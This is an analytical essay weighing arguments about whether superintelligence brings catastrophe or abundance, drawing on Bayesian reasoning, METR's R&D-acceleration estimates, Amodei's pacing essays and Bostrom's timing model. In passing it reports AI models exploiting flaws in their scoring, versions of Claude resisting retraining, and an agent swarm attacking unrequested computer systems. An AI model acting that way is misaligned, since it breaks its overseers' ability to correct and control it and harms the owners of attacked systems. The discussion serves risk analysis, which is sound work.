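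They are much weaker evidence for alien drives in particular. A system that had picked up ordinary human vices from its training text could show most of the same behavior, so the evidence is nearly as likely under human drives as under alien ones. Some other cases are harder to explain as human. In one, a version of Claude playing the video game Minecraft repeatedly walled other players into a small box to protect them. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the Mechanize essay point by point, cites the obsession with spirals that several models developed.

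But human drives would not be very reassuring either. S.K. argues that aligning an AI with human drives might be no easier than it would have been to stop Germans from supporting the Nazis. A commenter on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues similarly argues that a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because their preferences would differ from other people's. The second premise requires an AI to want something incompatible with human survival or freedom, and people have often wanted such things. Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that most people do not want to kill everyone, and that many human-like AIs might restrain one another.

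The cookie example shows something slightly different from what they intended. People trust a colleague's cookies because they have known many colleagues and hardly any were poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. The comparison would also be closer if the office had fired everyone who didn't bring cookies. Cookies would then be poor evidence of generosity, but they still wouldn't suggest poison. Similarly, friendly talk from an AI that developers trained to talk that way reveals little about its goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, but Barnett and colleagues are right that this alone gives no reason to expect murder.

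The same forum discussion contains a good reply to the point about evolution. Training adjusts every number in the network, but developers do not choose the numbers themselves. They choose a fairly simple way of scoring behaviour and a standard rule for making adjustments, which a commenter argues could easily fit into DNA. Developers therefore have less control than the contrast with genes suggests. The example of moral education also has a weakness. S.K. points out that people raised to condemn sex outside marriage have often had it anyway. A person can absorb a rule and still act on other motives, which is close to what the first premise claims about AI.

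A theory also deserves less credit for a prediction if everyone else would have made it. Another commenter cites a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Such cases were familiar before MIRI existed. When today's models exploit flaws in their scoring, this supports Christiano's worry about grading, but it does little to support Yudkowsky and Soares's theory in particular, because people who knew the field could have predicted it without that theory.

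The charge that their theory cannot be tested is strongest where the theory deals with good behaviour. They write that unusual situations reveal what an AI really wants. Yet some versions of Claude behaved fairly well in an unusual situation, resisting attempts to retrain them to be harmful. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* answers that this isn't strong evidence, since an AI with only a fragile imitation of harmlessness would resist too. S.K. also quotes Yudkowsky's expectation that companies may eventually get AI-induced delusions under control with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". It is therefore unclear what result would count as reassuring. By the conservation of expected evidence, strange behaviour in unusual situations can support their theory only as far as its absence would have counted against it.

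It would help if people who expect catastrophe named in advance a result that would count against their view. For example, if training teaches AI systems what developers mean, fixing a fault in some situations should also make it rarer in very different ones. If training teaches only a fragile imitation of what developers want, the fix should hold in familiar situations and fail elsewhere. Both sides could accept this test before seeing the results, though a pass would only partly reassure someone who thinks much stronger systems will behave differently.

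### Whether the standard applies to both sides

The forecast of extinction is falsifiable in the strict sense. If people build superintelligence with present methods and are still flourishing decades later, Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong. But running that test means building the superintelligence they warn against.

People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A beginner playing against a strong chess program cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. People who expect catastrophe can therefore be unsure what next year's models will do and still have a view about superintelligence. But the chess forecast rests on thousands of earlier games, and forecasts about superintelligence have no such record. A good theory of an outcome usually also implies something about the events leading up to it. For example, an astronomer who expects an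 asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should be next month.

Forecasts of a benevolent superintelligence face the same difficulty. Barnett and colleagues point out that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI found problems and fixed them. They use this to reject Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that alignment must work on the first try. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect companies to make weak systems look well behaved, so the improvement does little to distinguish the two views. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will be kind should be able to name something about present systems that a well-informed pessimist would not also predict.

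A defender of abundance might answer that pessimists carry the burden of proof because technology has usually made life better. That argument about starting probabilities depends on superintelligence resembling earlier technologies, and it doesn't make the optimistic forecast any easier to test. If we ignore forecasts of catastrophe because they can't be tested, we should also ignore confident forecasts that superintelligence will be safe. We would then be uncertain about the outcome, which isn't a reason to expect abundance.

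### Doubts about rapid self-improvement

How quickly AI outgrows people matters to both cases for catastrophe, because slower growth would leave more time to notice and correct faults. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks defenders of this idea assume extraordinary growth without giving extraordinary evidence. In one model Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of population growth, which implied that the world would have infinitely many people by 2026.

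His other reasons concern what slows growth down.

- Good ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole becomes only ten times faster.
- Physical limits get in the way. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
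- Ability grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in playing strength.

Thorstad also answers the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who could design a computer when an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it gives no reason to expect such returns to continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

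These are good reasons to distrust a curve that reaches infinity in a year and a half. But a catastrophe might require much less growth. In Thorstad's example of a bottleneck, research still becomes ten times faster, so ten years of progress in AI would take one year. Thorstad also grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. Many such systems working together could be hard to control even if none was a thousand times cleverer than a person.

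Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, expects slower progress, but he still gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Slow self-improvement would also weaken the abundance view, at least on its usual timetable, because the forecast of a century's progress in a decade relies on a huge increase in research by AI.

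### Whether an argument can count as evidence

Much of what Yudkowsky and Soares rely on was already well known, such as how natural selection works and the fact that people use contraception. Barnett and colleagues think the argument deserves little weight without new observations. A commenter on their essay replies that if something in the future logically implies a danger, it is silly to object that there is no empirical evidence for it.

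Bayes' rule seems at first to support the critics, because of what philosophers call the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour described in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). Astronomers had known since 1859 that the point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra shift, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But they already knew about the shift, so its probability was 1 whether general relativity was true or false. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and the shift should have given the theory no support.

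One answer, which Daniel Garber developed in 1983, is that physicists did learn something in 1915, namely that general relativity implies the shift. An ideal reasoner would have known this as soon as anyone stated the theory, but real people don't see every logical consequence of what they know. Ian Hacking had already proposed, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), that a theory of rational belief should allow for this. Someone betting on a distant digit of pi can sensibly give each possibility a probability of one in ten, even though mathematics already settles the answer. If they then work out the digit, they should change those probabilities, although they have observed nothing new about the world.

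In the same way, someone might know how companies train AI and that evolution produced people who use contraception, without having considered what these facts together suggest about superintelligence. If the argument is good, following it should change their forecast.

How much a convincing argument for catastrophe should change a reader's estimate depends on how often equally convincing arguments turn out to be wrong. Suppose a reader finds 60 percent of the arguments for true claims of this kind convincing, and 20 percent of the arguments for false ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a 5 percent probability of catastrophe to about 14 percent. If a skilled writer could convince the reader of a false claim as easily as a true one, being convinced should not change the estimate. An argument that has survived years of criticism from capable opponents deserves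 more weight than one that only seems persuasive on first reading.

The rule also works in the other direction. A reader who expected the book to make a strong case and finds a weak one should become less worried, but should be cautious about how much less, because a weak presentation may leave out the best version of an argument. The forum commenter who worried about a superintelligent human makes this complaint about the Mechanize essay, finding the book's version fairly weak but arguing that critics should answer the strongest version available.

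The argument for expecting catastrophe depends on premises that logic alone cannot establish. One concerns whether training determines what an AI comes to want. Experiments on how training works could test that premise and so change how much weight the argument deserves.

### Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out a simple way to weigh such arguments in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, which physicists had argued was extremely unlikely to destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues pointed out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster assuming that the argument behind it is sound. The theory might be false, the model might leave something out, or the arithmetic might contain a mistake. In 1954, for example, an American hydrogen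 bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert.

The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is not) × P(not sound)

Suppose an argument would, if sound, make catastrophe 95 percent likely. A reader gives it a 20 percent chance of being sound and would otherwise put the risk at 2 percent. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 percentage points, to the reader's overall estimate. The possibility that it is unsound adds 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6 points, for a total of about 21 percent.

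This reader thinks the argument is probably wrong, and should still be about ten times as worried as someone who has dismissed it completely. The result depends heavily on the chance that the argument is sound:

| Chance that the argument is sound | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3 percent |
| 5 percent | 7 percent |
| 20 percent | 21 percent |
| 80 percent | 76 percent |

The reader's total probability of catastrophe hardly depends on how extreme the argument's conclusion is. If the argument made catastrophe certain instead of 95 percent likely, that total would rise by only one percentage point. An argument can therefore be decisive only for someone who is already very confident that it is sound.

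That confidence is hard to reach when an argument has several steps, which is one reason some forecasters distrust long arguments. The case for extinction holds only if training produces the wrong goals, AI becomes far stronger than people, those goals leave no room for human survival, and nobody corrects the fault in time. Someone who gives each step a two-thirds chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 20 percent for all four.

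The 2 percent also matters, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. A reader who rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's argument may still take Christiano's worry about grading seriously. If that reader put the risk at 10 percent without the stronger argument, the total would be 27 percent.

Arguments for safety need the same treatment. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that developers will be able to find and fix faults in AI as they go, as Barnett and colleagues expect. They put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent if developers can do this and 15 percent if they can't. Their overall estimate should be 3.8 percent, nearly four times the 1 percent they would give if they trusted the argument completely.

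The correction is larger for more extreme claims. In the forum discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one commenter put the chance that a single person or AI will come to dominate everyone else within ten years below 0.001 percent, noting for comparison that Elon Musk's wealth was only about half a percent of the value of all listed companies. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that this reasoning is sound, and that the risk would be 5 percent if it were not. The total risk is then about 0.05 percent, 50 times the commenter's limit. Almost all of it comes from the 1 percent chance of a mistake, so making the original figure even smaller would barely change the total. To justify an estimate as low as the commenter's, one would need to be extremely sure of the reasoning, or have separate grounds for thinking the risk is tiny even if the reasoning is wrong.

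## The case for expecting abundance but slowing down

Amodei and Altman both expect abundance but want AI development to slow down. Amodei made the fullest case for this position in two essays in 2026.

### What changed Amodei's mind

The September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, opens with the benefits of AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He knows slow progress can do harm, but he gives two reasons for slowing down anyway.

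Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been improving drastically faster, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Amodei fears that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. He is also concerned about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

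When people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because he could not see what developers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much. Studying them for signs of misalignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do these things, so researchers can learn from them what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

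This is a good argument about when time is most useful. But if models become more informative as they become more dangerous, the best moment to slow down is shortly before the danger becomes serious, and nobody knows when that is.

Amodei's two reasons changed his view of what companies should do, but neither is a reason to doubt what superintelligence could do for people. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies should keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, while outsiders check the work. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced ones), as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

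### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind in 2026, but about when superintelligence will arrive. Early in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). His new estimate doesn't settle whether superintelligence will be good for people.

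Patel relies partly on figures from the companies themselves. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. These figures measure how heavily researchers use AI, but not how much faster they make progress as a result.

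METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure that directly. Its team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

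The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the test scores, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

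Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves.

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are improving faster than before, they must more than double their pace for overall progress to double. If the two had contributed equally, methods would have to improve three times as fast.
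2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour. Tripling that pace without extra computing power takes nine times the labour.

Cotra allows for other assumptions and gets a range of about 4 to 9. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because each discovery takes more work than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times.

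The arithmetic greatly magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table applies the two steps to different estimates of the overall speed-up. It assumes that AI causes all of the speed-up and that computing power and methods had contributed equally.

| Overall progress | Improvement in methods | Researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as much |
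| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

METR's range is consistent with AI having helped researchers modestly or having transformed their work. Informal reports from staff suggest it has transformed their work, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Patel's other evidence comes from mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or discovering new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know which method produces a better model. Much of the work is persistently trying many ideas and borrowing from neighbouring fields, which AI already does well. As an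 example, he cites an AI researcher he knows who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. As with Amodei's example of CRISPR, hindsight may make the discovery look easier than it was.

Cindy Wu raised a harder objection in an online reply to Patel. Before an AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that measures real ability and that the AI can't cheat, and Wu thinks this is most of the work. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. That is a fair reply for general ability, but it is less convincing for safety, because nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model has the goals its developers intended.

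Patel accepts that current systems are worse than people at almost everything. He expects AI to become very good at AI research first and at other work soon afterwards, so someone who sees little change in their own job has only weak evidence against his view.

The METR report surprised many specialists. For example, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) changed his view only slightly, and argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who changed theirs a lot should have done so earlier, because company staff had been saying the same thing for months. But staff may have reasons to exaggerate, so it was reasonable to give more weight to an outside team that had seen the data.

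### Why speed matters

Optimists and pessimists both expected AI to speed up research, so the speed-up is weak evidence for either view over the other. It matters mainly because it leaves less time to notice and fix mistakes.

Suppose current models have a fault that does little harm now but would be disastrous in a much stronger system. If developers are four years from building that system and fixing the fault takes three years of research, they finish with a year to spare. If AI progress then doubles in speed but safety research doesn't, the stronger system arrives in two years and the fix comes a year late. To finish in time, developers would have to do the safety research at least 1.5 times as fast, or slow down enough to delay the system by a year.

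AI could supply some of that extra speed. Amodei thinks well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against badly built ones. Tools that help researchers make models more capable could also help make those models safer. If AI doubled the speed of both kinds of research, the fix in the example would take a year and a half and again arrive before the danger. So faster progress is a problem only if safety work falls behind.

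There are two reasons to expect slowing down to help. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which many questions about a model's goals lack. Some of the necessary work is also political. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the slow, sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. AI can draft a law quickly, but legislators still have to agree on it.

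Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that any plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence will not arrive in 2027, even though he thinks it probably won't, and that a plan is also bad if it fails when superintelligence takes longer. Someone who expected decades of gradual adjustment should therefore become less confident of abundance if they learn that progress has doubled in speed, unless they also learn that safety research has kept up.

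### What would make Anthropic stop

In his November essay, Part 2, Amodei argues that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

It is hard to think of an observation that would meet this condition. Amodei claims that safe development is possible, and any number of failures would show only that those attempts had failed. He also holds that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, so he could attribute each failure to bad choices. He took the Hugging Face incident as a reason for every company to be more careful. That was a reasonable response, but someone who thought safe development impossible could cite the same incident as evidence.

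Amodei does respond to evidence, since events persuaded him to support a slowdown he had earlier thought pointless. But slowing down lets Anthropic keep building AI, whereas stopping would end the project its founders created it to pursue. Because the company's leaders have more to lose by concluding that they should stop, a condition for stopping that depends on their beliefs is less reliable than one for slowing down.

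Anthropic has written a more specific condition elsewhere. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

- it observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research
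- the cause is plausibly AI doing AI research, and not just more computing power or other inputs

Whether Anthropic's models had crossed its thresholds was still open to disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for investors that it had met the acceleration threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that this is consistent with Anthropic's judgment the day before that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own.

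Judgement was still needed, but the number let outsiders argue with the company about a definite claim. A condition for stopping could do the same. Anthropic might promise, for example, to stop if, a year from now, outside auditors still could not find goals that researchers had planted in test models. Failing that test would show that auditors could not reliably tell whether a model was safe, which is a good reason not to build a stronger one, even though it would not prove that safe AI is impossible. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027. That policy could include such a condition.

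### Commercial interest

Amodei runs a company that makes money from AI, which is a reason to read his writing about it with care. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". When the September essay appeared, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to list on the stock market, and Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring rivals to adopt testing practices it already follows.

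A speaker's interests affect how strongly a statement counts as evidence of what they believe. Suppose a company leader who believes AI is dangerous has a 60 percent chance of saying so in public. One who doesn't believe it might still have a 30 percent chance, because warnings make a product sound powerful and can lead to rules that burden competitors. A public warning is then twice as likely from a leader who believes it as from one who doesn't. That likelihood ratio of 2 makes the warning weak evidence that the leader believes it.

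A leader who believed the company could build AI safely would almost certainly say so, but so would most leaders who privately doubted it. If the chances are 95 and 80 percent, a believer is only about 1.2 times as likely to say it as a doubter. Commercial interest is therefore a stronger reason to discount Amodei's optimism about safety than to discount his warnings. Neither calculation shows whether a sincere leader is right.

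Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He says Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He thinks Amodei has to take this position because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI to set a safety example that competitors will copy. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. The two disagree about whether careful management will be enough for superintelligence, and Amodei's account of good practice at Anthropic does little to settle that.

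Sacrifices are usually better evidence of belief than statements. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security, is moving over 100 more, and has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought that caution would cost the company little or improve its reputation, although the rise could have other explanations.

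Karpf's deeper objection is that company leaders should not decide how fast AI develops, however sincere they are. Amodei compares his proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees, to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He adds that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn will eventually apply for a job at the company. He thinks the evaluators are more likely to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

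This criticism applies to METR's assessment too, because Anthropic controlled what the team could see and publish. It is a weaker objection to Part 2, which Amodei wrote two months after Karpf's article. There he proposes laws that would make testing mandatory and let the government or licensed outsiders block a model's training as well as its release. He also argues that obeying such laws should not protect companies from lawsuits. If these proposals became law, Anthropic would no longer be the sole judge of whether its models were safe enough.

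### Critics who want a full stop or no slowdown

Olle Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop building such systems even if its rivals continue, thinks Amodei's slowdown is far too small. Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model to improve future ones for the first 14 days after training it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that people will lose control after six more generations of models, and calculates that the promise would delay this by 84 days. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The comparison fits only if catastrophe is likely on the present course and a few extra months would not change that. Amodei rejects both assumptions, and he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days if the law imposes it on every company.

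Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, rejects a slowdown altogether. He told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, he had said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. President Trump went further and called the dangers of AI a "hoax" in a phone call that Huang took on stage (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, 2026). Nvidia profits when AI companies buy more chips, so Huang's reassurance warrants at least as much skepticism as Amodei's.

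In the same interview, Huang made the more reasonable claim that the United States can move as fast as possible without releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). Companies have strong reasons to keep their products safe, since customers can leave and victims can sue. But Amodei also worries about the period before release, when a company uses a new model internally to build the next one. Customers never see that model, so they cannot press the company to make it safe.

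## The case for accepting a high risk because delay costs lives

If superintelligence would bring abundance, slowing AI down would mean that more people die before they can benefit. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, mostly from disease and ageing, which a superintelligence might be able to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk people alive today should accept to get those cures sooner. In many of his calculations, they should accept a risk that most people would find appalling.

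The argument doesn't require abundance to be likely, so evidence that makes someone less hopeful may leave their view of what to do unchanged.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Everyone alive today will die within some decades even if nobody builds superintelligence. Refusing to build it is therefore unlike refusing to play Russian roulette, the comparison some opponents make, because a person who refuses to play goes home unharmed. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small risk of death each day. Surgery might kill them at once or give them many healthy years. A sensible patient might accept a very dangerous operation, or might wait for a better surgeon if their heart could last that long.

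The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of only people who already exist. It leaves out what Bostrom calls "arcane" matters, such as whether we live in a simulation. It uses "catastrophe" to mean everyone dies.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will give everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

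Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The exact length of the new lifespan matters little as long as it is very long, since even 400 years would give a limit of 90 percent. But if superintelligence cured some diseases without slowing ageing, and people could expect 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

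The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, and m1 is the rate after a successful launch. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years make m0 1/40 and m1 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. If life became twice as good, the limit in the 60-year case would rise from 33 to 67 percent.

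These limits assume that everyone gets the treatments. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter asks what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got them. The average life would then lengthen by less than five hours. If one person in a hundred got the longer life, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below about 25 percent, but the other 99 would face that risk without benefiting. The argument therefore depends on superintelligence producing the gains and on those gains reaching people in general.

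Bostrom told another commenter that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be misleading. The figure is only the threshold below which life expectancy rises under these assumptions, and he adds several complications before drawing conclusions.

### Waiting for safer systems

The first complication is that developers can wait while research makes the launch safer. Suppose the risk starts at p0 and falls by the same proportion every year. After t years it is

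p(t) = p0 × e^(−rt)

where r is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 percent a year. The average person's remaining years, if the launch comes at time t, are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p(t)) / m1

The first part counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting makes success more likely but means that fewer people live to see it. These effects balance, and E(t) is at its highest, when the risk has fallen to

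(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If the risk is already below that level, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives this level for several rates of safety progress, along with the best delay for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none | never launch |
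| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

In the top right corner, someone who is 99 percent sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and who expects no progress on safety, should oppose ever launching it, even if they care only about people alive today. If they instead expect the risk to fall by a tenth each year, they should wait about 16 years.

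Less extreme estimates can also justify a delay. Paul Christiano's figures imply a takeover risk of well over 30 percent if superintelligence arrives at full speed. If a takeover killed everyone, and the risk started at 30 percent and fell by a tenth each year, the best delay would be about four and a half years.

Oddly, the table also implies that discovering safety research had almost stalled would be a reason to hurry. Starting from a 50 percent risk, people should wait 9.4 years if the research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, but should launch immediately if it cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year. Bostrom explains that slow progress makes waiting less worthwhile, while very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

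The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year because that gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But about 62 million people die each year, only 0.8 percent of the world's population, and most people are young enough to survive a delay of several years. At the actual death rate, with risk falling by 10 percent a year, the formula gives a launch threshold of about 6 percent risk instead of 19. This correction matters less for long delays, because the death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged, but someone starting from a 20 percent risk would still wait years rather than eight months.

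### Discounting and the value of extra years

So far the calculation has given a year of life in the distant future the same value as one today. Many people care less about distant benefits, so Bostrom next discounts future years by 3 percent annually. Because most of the 1,400 years are very far away, discounting reduces their total value to about 33 years, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life. If safety never improved, launching would then be worthwhile only below a risk of about 44 percent.

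He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which makes people more eager to launch. Once the benefit is large enough, increasing it further gives them no more reason to hurry, because they then care mainly about surviving to enjoy it. That means balancing the risk of dying before the launch against the risk of dying from it.

The last adjustment accounts for the diminishing value of extra years. Ten more years probably mean more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it immediately. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula from economics, which values x years in proportion to x^0.74.

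This table adds the adjustments one at a time. The first column of figures gives the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching, and the other columns give the best length of delay if safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Highest risk, launch now or never | Delay from 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
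| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life also becomes twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years also matter less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The highest tolerable risk depends heavily on assumptions about what people value, and no observation of AI could settle those assumptions. The delays vary less, and in every row someone who puts the risk at 50 percent and expects safety research to make steady progress should wait several years.

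The exponent of 0.74 is a typical estimate from health economics, but it describes someone fairly willing to gamble. That person would take the coin toss if heads multiplied the value of their remaining life by about 2.6. Someone who would refuse it even for ten times the value should accept much less risk than the last row allows.

### Studying the real system

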